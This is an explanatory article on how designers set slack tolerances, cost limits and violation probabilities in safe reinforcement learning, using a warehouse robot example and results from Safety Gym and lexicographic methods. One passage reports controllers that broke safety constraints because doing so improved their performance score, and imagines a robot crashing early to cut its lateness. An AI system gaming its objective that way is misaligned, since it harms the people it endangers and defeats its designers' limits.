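# How slack tolerances, cost limits and violation probabilities are chosen in safe reinforcement learning

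## The three numbers a designer sets

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep harm low. The designer has to define "low" with a number, and three kinds are common. A slack is the most the agent may give up on a more important goal to do better on a less important one. A cost limit is the highest average amount of harm allowed per run. A violation probability is the highest allowed chance that anything unsafe happens during a stated period.

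People choose these numbers. In the 2019 OpenAI report *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei call the cost limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that the learning algorithm takes as given.

### A robot and its route

Take a warehouse robot whose route has 50 decision points. At each one people may be crossing. The robot can wait for them to pass, which takes a minute, or use a shortcut, which takes no extra time but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision. Its owner has three goals, in order of importance: avoid people, arrive on time, save energy. (The figures are illustrative.)

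A policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, where the state covers whatever bears on the choice, such as the robot's position and the people nearby. Training changes the policy. One trip is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, 50 for this robot. At each step t the robot receives a reward $r_t$, and the total is the return:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{49}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

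The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 give later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, an event at the fiftieth decision counts about 61 percent as much as the same event at the first. Designers often discount harm in the same way, which is odd because a collision at the end of the route does as much harm as one at the start. With γ = 1, every step counts equally.

A cost signal, separate from the reward, measures harm. It is usually 1 for each unsafe time step and 0 otherwise, which is the default in Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released. $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are the expected return and expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, meaning the averages over very many episodes.

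### Strict priority and slack

The owner's ranking of goals suggests a lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. Give each policy a list of scores, one per goal, with the most important first. Then list u beats list v if

$$u_1=v_1,\;\dots,\;u_{k-1}=v_{k-1}\ \text{ and }\ u_k>v_k\ \text{ for some }k.$$

Lexicographic order ranks two vectors by the first entry where they differ and ignores the rest. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) compares the deciding position to a tiebreaker.

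Under this rule the robot waits at all 50 points and arrives 50 minutes late. It would do the same if each shortcut had a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, because any gain in safety outweighs any delay. Punctuality counts only when two options are exactly equally safe, and energy only when they also tie on time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a small planning example in which the best policy gives up a large reward for a safer path from one starting state, but takes the reward from another, where both directions carry equal risk. Such ties are rare in practice, and rarer still for a learning agent, whose estimates for two equally safe actions will almost never match exactly.

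A very large penalty for collisions does not reproduce strict priority. Suppose a collision loses a million points and a minute saved earns one. The robot will then accept any one-minute shortcut with a collision risk below one in a million, and a larger penalty only lowers that threshold. Shakerinava and colleagues state the underlying preference as an axiom, Safety First, under which adding any probability of catastrophe to a safe prospect makes it worse than every safe prospect. This breaks continuity, the assumption in expected utility theory that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as a middling one. Without continuity, representing the preference takes a list of numbers rather than a single one. They allow that an ordinary reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. For this robot, a penalty worth more than 1,000 minutes would keep it waiting everywhere.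 They also concede that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

An owner who wants the robot to arrive some time today therefore has to say how much safety the lower goals may use up. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a sequence of shrinking sets of policies. Begin with all policies, $\Pi_0$, and for each goal i in turn keep

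$$\Pi_i=\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\tau_i\}.$$

A policy is considered for the next goal only if its score on goal i is within $\tau_i$ of the best available score. This $\tau_i$ is called the slack, or tolerance, and setting it to zero restores strict priority. For example, if the safety score is minus the expected number of collisions per route, its slack might be 0.01. Waiting everywhere scores zero and each shortcut subtracts 0.001, so the robot may take ten shortcuts, and it arrives 40 minutes late. The energy goal then determines which ten it takes. This example applies the slack once, to the whole route, but algorithms that apply it at every decision let small losses add up.

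### The cost limit

Most of the field works with a different formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of states, actions and chance transitions between states. The constrained version adds one or more cost signals and a limit d on each:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger using less energy than its battery holds. The battery's capacity sets the limit in that case, but no comparable physical fact sets a limit on collisions or determines the customary Safety Gym limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

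For the robot, d = 0.01 collisions per route again permits ten shortcuts. Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may be random. With d = 0.0105, the robot would take ten shortcuts and then an eleventh with probability one half. The average also covers different starting points, so a policy can meet the limit even if trips from a busy loading dock are risky, provided that many other trips are low-risk.

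Ray and colleagues justify a fixed limit by arguing that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Lexicographic methods can apply the same idea with a threshold, a fixed score past which improvement on a goal stops counting. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such thresholds and treats slack separately. It writes the threshold as τ, which Skalse and colleagues use for tolerance. The cutoff set by a slack moves with the best score the environment allows, whereas a threshold or a cost limit stays where the designer put it.

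### The violation probability

The owner may care less about the average number of collisions than about whether a route has one. A chance constraint expresses that directly:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some state on the route is unsafe}\big)\le\delta.$$

The probability that anything unsafe happens during the stated period must not exceed δ. The period matters because a limit of 1 percent per route is very different from 1 percent per decision. This form covers a whole episode at once and is called a joint chance constraint.

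With δ = 0.01 per route, the robot may again take ten shortcuts, which give a 0.996 percent chance of at least one collision. The two limits agree here because collisions are rare and brief. Suppose instead that the cost counts every time step of contact, and that one route in a hundred ends with the robot pressed against someone for ten steps. The violation probability is then 0.01, as the owner asked, but the expected cost is 0.1, ten times the limit.

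Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. So a policy that keeps this expected number at or below 0.01 also has a violation probability of at most 0.01, but the converse can fail.

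Agents learn poorly from the violation probability itself. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone and found that a signal recording only whether the episode stayed safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it is sparse. They trained on a per-step cost instead, designed so that any policy that meets the cost constraint also meets the chance constraint. For the warehouse robot, their method spreads δ = 0.01 over 50 steps, which allows 0.0002 per step. Discounting loosens the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, their formula bounds the violation probability at about 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

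Averaging the risk over the steps, instead of adding it up, gives too weak a test. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that every policy that keeps a whole episode safe with probability 1−δ passes the averaged test, but a policy can pass the test without keeping the whole episode that safe.

An optimiser may also use the violations that δ allows to improve its performance score. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports controllers that broke the constraint because doing so lowered their operating cost. In 1,000 simulated runs of its simplest test, the standard controller's average operating cost was 16.38 on safe runs and 0.96 on unsafe runs. When only safe runs counted towards the performance score, the average for unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while the average for safe runs was almost unchanged at 16.23. If a collision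 ended the warehouse robot's trip and stopped its lateness from accumulating, crashing early on one route in a hundred would improve its lateness score.

So the owner's single wish, roughly "no more than one collision in a hundred routes", has three numerical forms. They agree as long as waiting is perfectly safe. They come apart when people sometimes walk into the robot whatever it does:

| Setting | No background risk | Background risk of 0.004 collisions per route | Background risk of 0.02 collisions per route |
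|---|---|---|---|
| Slack τ = 0.01 | up to 0.01 expected collisions | up to 0.014 | up to 0.03 |
| Cost limit d = 0.01 | up to 0.01 expected collisions | up to 0.01 | no policy qualifies |
| Violation probability δ = 0.01 | up to a 1% chance per route | up to a 1% chance | no policy qualifies |

Skalse and colleagues say one advantage of the lexicographic approach is that the designer does not need to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. The disadvantage, shown in the last column, is that the robot with slack keeps working at three times the risk the owner had in mind.

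### Penalty weights and the Lagrange multiplier

A designer could try to avoid setting any of the three numbers by training on the reward minus a weighted cost, $J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)$. The weight w is the number of minutes of delay treated as equal to one collision. For the robot as described, each shortcut gains one minute and loses 0.001w. The robot therefore takes all 50 shortcuts if w is under 1,000 and none if w is over 1,000, and no weight makes it prefer exactly ten.

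Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, prove a similar result for the one-variable problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below ε. A penalty weight below 1 leaves the constraint with no effect on the solution. A weight above 1 drives sin x to zero, although the constraint only requires it to be at most ε. The correct solution, sin x = ε, lies between these two, and no weight reaches it.

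A weight works better when the shortcuts differ. Suppose the best one saves 5 minutes, the next 4.9, and so on down to 0.1. Any weight between 4,000 and 4,100 then makes the robot take ten shortcuts, but the designer would need to know every saving and every risk in advance to work that out. The weight also doesn't carry over to other warehouses. In a warehouse where each shortcut is half as risky, a robot with a weight of 4,050 takes 30 shortcuts, and its expected collisions rise to 0.015, which is 50% over the owner's limit.

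Ray and colleagues point out that the correct weight for a desired level of safety can't be determined before training. An agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high. Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight has no meaning on its own, that its effect is often nonlinear, and that every trial requires a full training run. In one of their examples, a systematic search took seven runs to find a weight that made a neural network shed at least half its parameters. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10 on each of eight simulated tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task.

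Fixed penalty weights can still work. In the humanoid's squatting task, Mestres and colleagues found that a penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as their constrained method. But they did not know how to choose that weight in advance, and on the drone, raising the penalties made training unstable.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty weight that the algorithm works out from the limit. The method rewrites the CMDP as

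$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

and alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and correcting λ by the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. When cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When cost falls below the limit, λ drops and the policy can go back to pursuing reward.

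When the shortcuts differ in usefulness and λ starts at 0, the robot takes all 50. Its expected cost is 0.05, above the limit d = 0.01, so λ rises and the robot drops the least useful shortcuts first. Once ten remain, the cost equals the limit and λ settles between 4,000 and 4,100. With d = 0.02, λ would settle between 3,000 and 3,100. In the half-as-risky warehouse with d = 0.01, it would settle between 6,000 and 6,200, and the robot would take 20 shortcuts and still meet the owner's limit. This procedure adjusts λ to the warehouse and to d, but someone still has to choose d.

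Spoor and colleagues note that in real training this simple update tends to oscillate, with frequent violations. If all 50 shortcuts are identical, for example, λ hovers around 1,000 while the policy flips between taking them all and taking none. Spoor and colleagues also repeat an earlier judgement that finding the best multiplier "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

Ramirez and colleagues also think stated limits improve accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and loosening the limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They think penalties may suit soft preferences better, and they grant that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data. A robot that stays within 0.01 collisions per route in simulation could exceed that limit in a real warehouse with busier aisles.

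## Slack tolerances: what they mean, how they are set and what they can give away

A slack of 0.01 expected collisions per route lets the warehouse robot take ten of its 50 shortcuts if the algorithm adds up the risk over the whole route. Several well-known algorithms instead check the slack at each decision. Each shortcut adds only 0.001 expected collisions, so all 50 pass the check, and the chance of a collision on the route rises to 4.9 percent, about five times what the owner intended.

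### Thresholds and slacks

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes, which is a threshold, and one who accepts a trip up to 20 percent longer than the fastest possible one, which is a slack. If roadworks raise the fastest possible time to 40 minutes, no route meets the threshold, but the slack now permits a trip of up to 48 minutes.

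Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed the threshold version for reinforcement learning in 1998. Their algorithm replaces the value Q of each action with min(c, Q), where c is a threshold. Any two actions worth at least c then tie, and the algorithm uses the next goal to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues describe this algorithm as their own method with a slack of zero. The slack can be zero because applying the threshold makes those actions tie exactly.

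In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) objected that a strict order of goals rules out reasonable trades, such as accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. They therefore gave each goal a slack δ, measured from the best achievable value in the goal's own unit. They also let the order of the goals change with the situation. A factory might put quality first with no slack at a critical stage of production, and cost first with some slack elsewhere.

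A designer who does not know the scale of the rewards can't easily name a slack in their units. For that case Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportion of the best value in the current state:

$$\tau=\sigma\cdot\big|\max_a Q(s,a)\big|,\qquad 0<\sigma<1.$$

They also mention storing the values at low numerical precision and letting the rounding error serve as the tolerance.

When the slack is a proportion σ of the best achievable value, its size depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose σ = 0.05. If the robot's top goal is the probability of finishing the route without a collision, the best value is 1 and the slack is 0.05, which allows every shortcut. If the top goal is minus the expected number of collisions, the best value is 0, so the slack is 0 and the robot waits everywhere, even though the two goals are nearly the same. On the second scale, the slack also grows with the danger.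 If even the safest policy has an expected cost of 10, the robot may add up to 0.5 more.

Slack can also apply to the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions, which is how Zhang and colleagues define it, according to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. This kind of slack is hard to translate into harm. Suppose a policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where Q is the action's survival probability and the temperature T sets how random the policy is. If one action has a survival probability of 1 and another 0.98, the difference in danger is always 2 percentage points, but the policy picks them 88 and 12 percent of the time with T = 0.01 and 55 and 45 percent of the time with T = 0.1.

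Slack always permits a loss on the higher-priority goal, so whether it makes an agent safer or more dangerous depends on the order of the goals. The warehouse robot puts safety first, so more slack permits more harm. Wray and colleagues' main example is a car that can drive itself on larger roads. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, and slack lets the trip take seconds longer so that the car can drive itself more. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to reduce side effects that designers failed to foresee. Their agent learns from feedback how bad a side effect is, and more slack lets it sacrifice more performance on its main task to avoid one. They report that this mitigated the side effects in three test problems.

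### The filter, step by step

Lexicographic Q-learning, in Skalse and colleagues' version, keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for every goal i, state s and action a. It is the discounted total on goal i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best course still open to it. To choose an action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. With a small probability, 5 percent in their experiments, it picks any action at random, so that it keeps exploring.
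2. Otherwise it starts with all the actions available in the state.
3. It finds the highest $Q_1$ among them and discards every action more than τ below that.
4. Among the remaining actions it finds the highest $Q_2$, discards every action more than τ below that, and continues in the same way through the other goals.
5. It picks at random from whatever is left.

Suppose the robot can wait, take a shortcut or sprint across. Its chances of finishing the route unharmed are 1, 0.98 and 0.95 respectively, and waiting takes one minute longer than either alternative. With τ = 0.02, the first filter removes the sprint. The second removes waiting, because one minute is more than 0.02 minutes. Only the shortcut remains, so energy use does not affect the choice.

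In this example, the same τ amounts to two percentage points of survival on the safety goal and 1.2 seconds on punctuality. In their supplementary material, Skalse and colleagues give the general form of the algorithm, which allows a separate tolerance for each goal and each state.

After each step the agent corrects its estimates:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\Delta_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

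Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions there that pass the filters of all goals above i. The top goal has no filter above it, so its maximum is over every action, and $Q_1$ converges to the best achievable safety values whatever the slack is. At each crossing, the robot therefore estimates the shortcut's safety as if it would wait at every later crossing, which it won't do.

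The agent also has no record of the slack it has already used. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that Vamplew and colleagues found a related fault in the threshold version, which fails when the higher-priority goal gives rewards along the way because it can't account for rewards already received. A robot allowed ten shortcuts would need to know how many it had taken. A designer could add that count to the state, but the robot would then have many more states to learn about.

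### How small losses add up

Now suppose each shortcut carries a 2 percent collision risk, and the top goal is to maximize the probability of finishing the route without a collision. At every crossing, waiting has a value of 1 and taking the shortcut has a value of 0.98. A slack of 0.02 per decision therefore allows every shortcut, and the robot takes all 50 because they make it more punctual. Its probability of finishing without a collision is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so it hits someone on nearly two routes in three.

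The table compares three ways of applying the slack, for this warehouse and for the original one with its 0.1 percent shortcuts.

| Slack on the probability of finishing unharmed | Shortcuts with 0.1% risk | Shortcuts with 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for the whole route | 20 taken, 2% chance of a collision | 1 taken, 2% chance |
| 0.02 at each decision | 50 taken, 4.9% chance | 50 taken, 64% chance |
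| 0.0004 at each decision | none taken | none taken |

In the last row, the slack per decision is 0.02 divided by the 50 decisions, which keeps the total loss within 0.02 even in the worst case but also stops the robot from taking any shortcuts. In the original warehouse, no uniform slack per decision gives the 20 shortcuts of the first row, because any value below 0.001 allows none and any value above it allows all 50.

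For a process that goes on indefinitely, the worst case follows from a short sum. An action within τ of the best loses at most τ. If the agent does the same at the next step it loses up to τ again, discounted by γ, and so on:

$$\tau+\gamma\tau+\gamma^2\tau+\dots=\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any slack τ, the learned policy's loss on the top goal is in the limit at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the agent may lose up to 20 units of discounted return on that goal.

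The underlying bound is tight, as an example with one state and two actions shows. The first action gives a reward of τ at every step and the second gives none. The values of the two actions differ by exactly τ, so the filter allows both, and the agent can choose the second one forever to serve a lower-priority goal. With the same figures, it collects no reward when it could have collected 20.

The bound depends on γ as much as on τ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent give more weight to the distant future, but it also raises the worst-case loss from 20 to 200 for the same τ. On a route of 50 decisions the sum has only 50 terms, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 39.5τ.

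The same limit applies to the second goal when the policy is compared with the one that follows the strict order. From the third goal on, Skalse and colleagues can offer no guarantee without further assumptions. Suppose one of the robot's shortcuts runs up a steep ramp. The slack on safety allows the shortcut and the time saved eliminates waiting, so the robot may take it however much energy the climb uses. Skalse and colleagues also can't rule out a policy that keeps oscillating, though they think it unlikely.

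### Slack small enough for the guarantees

Skalse and colleagues need slack for a humbler reason than the owner's wish to arrive some time today. A small positive τ lets a learner treat two equally safe actions as equal even though its estimates for them differ slightly. They prove that the algorithm converges to the strictly lexicographic policy if the states and actions are finite in number, the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and

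$$0<\tau<\min_{i,\,s,\,a\neq a'}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')\big|,$$

where $q_i$ stands for the true values. So τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, on any goal, in any state. Read literally, no τ meets this condition if two actions tie exactly, and exact ties are the only cases in which a strict order consults the lower goals. The proof goes through if the minimum covers only gaps that are not zero.

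Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong" and say that a designer generally can't know the upper limit in advance. The original warehouse requires a τ below 0.001, but if some corridor offered two routes whose risks differed by one in a million, τ would have to be below a millionth. The owner would therefore need to know the smallest difference in risk anywhere in the building before training the robot. A very small τ also lengthens training, because the estimates for equal actions have to agree to within τ before the filter treats them as tied. Skalse and colleagues expect good behaviour in practice if τ is small, or if it shrinks towards zero slowly enough during training.

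Wray and colleagues start from the total the designer is willing to lose. To keep the loss on a goal within δ from every state, they allow each single decision to lose only

$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

This is the same calculation in reverse. With γ = 0.99, each decision may use one percent of the total. The paper describes this as a worst-case guarantee, which covers an agent that gives up the maximum allowed at every step, and says that users can relax it in practice. If γ = 1, the formula allows no slack.

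*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* points out that slacks that satisfy Wray and colleagues' bound are generally too tight to express what a user wants, while larger ones lose the guarantee. A driver willing to lose ten seconds on a trip could, at γ = 0.99, lose only a tenth of a second at any one intersection, and few real detours are that short. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein noticed the same problem in 2015 and thought an algorithm that ignores the bound could still be useful, though without a guarantee. Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a version for settings where the agent can't observe the full state, which is also proved correct only within "strong slack bounds".

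Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that the tight version, which restricts actions state by state, overconstrains the agent. They cite Pineda and colleagues for the result that the policies it produces can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In the 2 percent warehouse, for example, a slack of 0.02 for the whole route permits one shortcut, but a slack of 0.0004 per decision permits none, so the robot has to forgo the shortcut however much time it would save.

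Pineda and colleagues avoid the filter by solving a sequence of constrained problems. The planner first finds the lowest achievable cost on the top goal and adds the slack to get a cost limit. It then finds the best policy for the second goal under that limit, adds the second slack to get another limit, and moves on to the third goal. For the original warehouse robot, the lowest expected number of collisions is 0 and the slack is 0.01, so the limit is 0.01 and the shortest delay under it is 40 minutes. If the slack on punctuality is 5 minutes, the robot then saves as much energy as it can without exceeding 0.01 expected collisions or a delay of 45 minutes.

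Slack in this form is a cost limit measured from the best achievable value. Each problem in the chain has a solution, because the best policy for one goal always meets the limits for the next. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over ordinary constrained problems, where an overly tight limit may leave no policy that meets it. As with any cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise. In their example, one path has a cost of 0 on the first goal and 1 on the second, and another has a cost of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3 on the first goal, the best policy takes the second path 30 percent of the time, for an expected second cost of 0.7. A deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice, can only take the first path, at a second cost of 1. The action filter of Wray and colleagues searches only for deterministic policies. Finding the best deterministic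 policy under a slack for the whole trip is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

These are planning methods, which need the transition probabilities in advance. Skalse and colleagues offer an approach better suited to a learner. Their second family of algorithms trains the policy directly and requires its overall score on each higher goal to stay within τ of a reference score, so the slack applies to the policy as a whole and small losses don't accumulate. The reference is the score the learner has reached on that goal, which may be below the best possible score if training has stalled. The slack is included because the Lagrange multiplier method requires some policy that meets the constraints with a margin. In this family τ decays to zero, since the algorithms are still meant to enforce strict priority.

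A uniform slack can fail even when nothing accumulates. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes a small maze where the first priority is to reach the exit, which gives a reward only on arrival, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The exit is two steps from the start with a bad tile in between, and a safe detour takes four steps. If the threshold equals the exit reward, discounting puts every action before the last step below the threshold, so the agent takes the shortest path, across the bad tile. Without discounting, every action is worth the full reward because the agent could still reach the exit later, so it has no need to ever go there.

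The paper says that slack has a similar defect but does not work out the details. With an exit reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, going straight is worth 0.9. Walking into the wall beside the start, which leaves the agent where it is, is worth 0.81, and the first step of the detour is worth 0.729. If the slack is below 0.09, the agent can only go straight across the bad tile. If the slack is between 0.09 and 0.171, the agent can also walk into the wall, and it will do so forever because the wall carries no penalty. A slack of at least 0.171 allows the detour, but walking into the wall scores just as well on the second goal. Therefore, no uniform slack makes the agent take the detour reliably.

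That paper's remedy removes the filter. It trains the policy on the first goal until that goal reaches its threshold, then on the second, adjusting each training step so that it does not undo the first. This requires choosing an angle, which sets how cautious the adjustment is, and optionally a buffer, which sets how far above its threshold a goal must be before training on lower goals may reduce it. The buffer was zero in the experiments. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes when the top goal was avoiding bad tiles, and 4 of 10 did when it was reaching the exit.

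### Slack values that researchers have used

Wray and colleagues express their slack in seconds of travel time, a unit that a driver can judge. They built a route planner on real road maps of parts of ten American cities. The driver is attentive or tired, and an attentive driver has a 10 percent chance of becoming tired at each transition. The car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Travel time counts the seconds on the road plus five seconds for each intersection, and fatigue builds up mainly when a tired driver steers by hand. The planner puts fatigue first when the driver is tired and time first when the driver is attentive. In the attentive case it allows a slack of 10 seconds in the expected time to the destination, which favours roads that allow automation.

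On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the planner chose a more direct route for the attentive driver and a longer, automated one for the tired driver, as intended. We can learn little about the slack from this, because the route changed as a result of changing which goal comes first. The paper compares no other slack values and does not report how many of the 10 seconds the planner used. Its numerical results are computation times. On the largest map, of New York, the method took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 14,500 for a weighted sum of the goals, so respecting the order and the slack added about 12 percent.

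Skalse and colleagues set the slack tolerance τ as a proportion of the best value. They used 1 percent on randomly generated problems, 5 percent on two of their three safety tasks and 0.1 percent on the third. They list these values among the experiment settings and don't derive any of them from a level of acceptable harm. The agents had to minimise cost first and then maximise reward.

In CartSafe, the task with the 0.1 percent slack, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The filter method, run with a neural network, earned the most reward of the algorithms that learned fairly safe behaviour. In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction. With a 5 percent slack, the filter method was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. This may be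 because the slack is proportional to the expected cost. An agent that keeps well away from the unsafe squares has an expected cost near zero, so a 5 percent slack allows almost no additional cost for reaching the goal.

The third task, Intersection, requires the agent to drive a car through dense traffic, with a cost of 1 for each collision. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions noticeably better than an agent acting at random, yet they still increased their reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic methods "fail gracefully" here by optimising the second goal, but this is worrying when the first goal is safety. When the learner can't tell which actions are safer, its estimates for all of them may fall within the slack, so the second goal alone decides what the car does.

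They also varied the slack directly, running the filter method in CartSafe with a fixed τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Performance changed with τ, but "fairly gradual[ly]". This is encouraging for a designer who has to guess, though it comes from one algorithm on one task. A gradual effect is likely when the actions differ from one another by many different amounts, because each increase in τ then admits a few more of them. In the original warehouse, every shortcut carries the same risk, so the whole effect would come in one jump at 0.001.

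Li and Czarnecki applied the idea to urban driving with neural networks, according to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the 1998 threshold method added bias to the learned values, a particular problem with neural networks, and that it relied on learning the true values, which nobody can guarantee. They therefore measured slack from the best value in each state and changed the update rule. Their method worked in a case study where the higher goal gave a reward only at the end of an episode and did not itself push the car to finish. This supports using slack instead of thresholds when a learner's estimates are imperfect, since an error that shifts every action's value by the same amount leaves the differences between actions unchanged. It doesn't stop slack from adding up, which happens even when the estimates are exact.

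### Slack around a cost limit

Slack has another use in constrained reinforcement learning. Some methods for CMDPs use no Lagrange multiplier and instead switch between two kinds of training step, reducing cost when the expected cost is above the limit d and increasing reward otherwise. Near the limit, training can swing back and forth, with each kind of step undoing part of the other. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) softens the switch by adding a slack around the limit, where the method can work on reward and cost together.

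To combine the two, they compare the gradients, which are the directions of change in the policy's parameters that most improve reward and most reduce cost. If the directions are at most 90 degrees apart, the method takes a weighted sum. If they conflict more than that, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{|g_c|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2}\,g_r.$$

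For example, let the reward gradient be (1, 0) and the direction that reduces cost be (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which reduces cost but does not change reward. After the correction, the two become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their average is now (0.25, 0.75), which reduces cost by the same amount and also improves reward. Gu and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than several established methods on two sets of simulated tasks.

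This slack is meant to stop the oscillation during training, but it can also affect how much harm the finished system does. A policy that settles in the part of the band above d exceeds the designer's limit. If the warehouse owner sets d = 0.01 and the band extends 0.002 above it, the robot could finish training with twelve shortcuts per route instead of ten.

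## Where the cost limits in benchmarks come from

Each unit of cost for the warehouse robot is a collision with a person, so its owner can say what a limit of 0.01 means. Researchers who compare algorithms on simulated tasks have no owner to ask, but they still need a value for the cost limit d, which is 25 in Safety Gym.

### The limit of 25

Safety Gym has 18 constrained tasks in which a simulated robot (a point, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box on a floor scattered with things to avoid. Each robot does each of these at two levels, the second more crowded. The software reports when a step is unsafe but doesn't set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to "the human designer of the system".

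"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets a cost limit of d = 25 for every constrained run. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5 percent of its time doing something unsafe. The paper calculates this rate but gives no reason for choosing it. It argues that safety requirements have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further doesn't matter. That would justify the limit if the saturation point were 25, but the paper doesn't identify the point for any of its 18 tasks.

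The value matters because it helps decide which algorithm wins. Under their ranking rule, any agent that breaks the limit is worse than every agent that keeps it, however much reward it earns. They allow for noise when they compare algorithms, and they score the size of a violation roughly as

$$\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-25)}{J_C^{\text{free}}-25},$$

where $J_C^{\text{free}}$ is the cost of an agent trained on the same task with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. A score of 0 means that the agent met the limit, and a score of 1 means that it was as unsafe as the unconstrained agent. Averaged over the 18 tasks, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.03 and earned 24 percent of the unconstrained return. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to respect the limit at every training update, scored 0.59 and earned 78 percent. The rule therefore prefers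 the first agent, although it earns less than a third as much reward as the second.

The same limit of 25 is also much harder to meet on some tasks than on others. PPO with a multiplier kept 35 percent of the unconstrained return on the level 1 tasks, 13 percent on level 2, and none with the Doggo robot. Each return is compared with that of an unconstrained agent on the same task, so the drop isn't explained by level 2 being harder for everyone. Some of it may still be a failure to learn. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with Doggo, but Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to do so safely.

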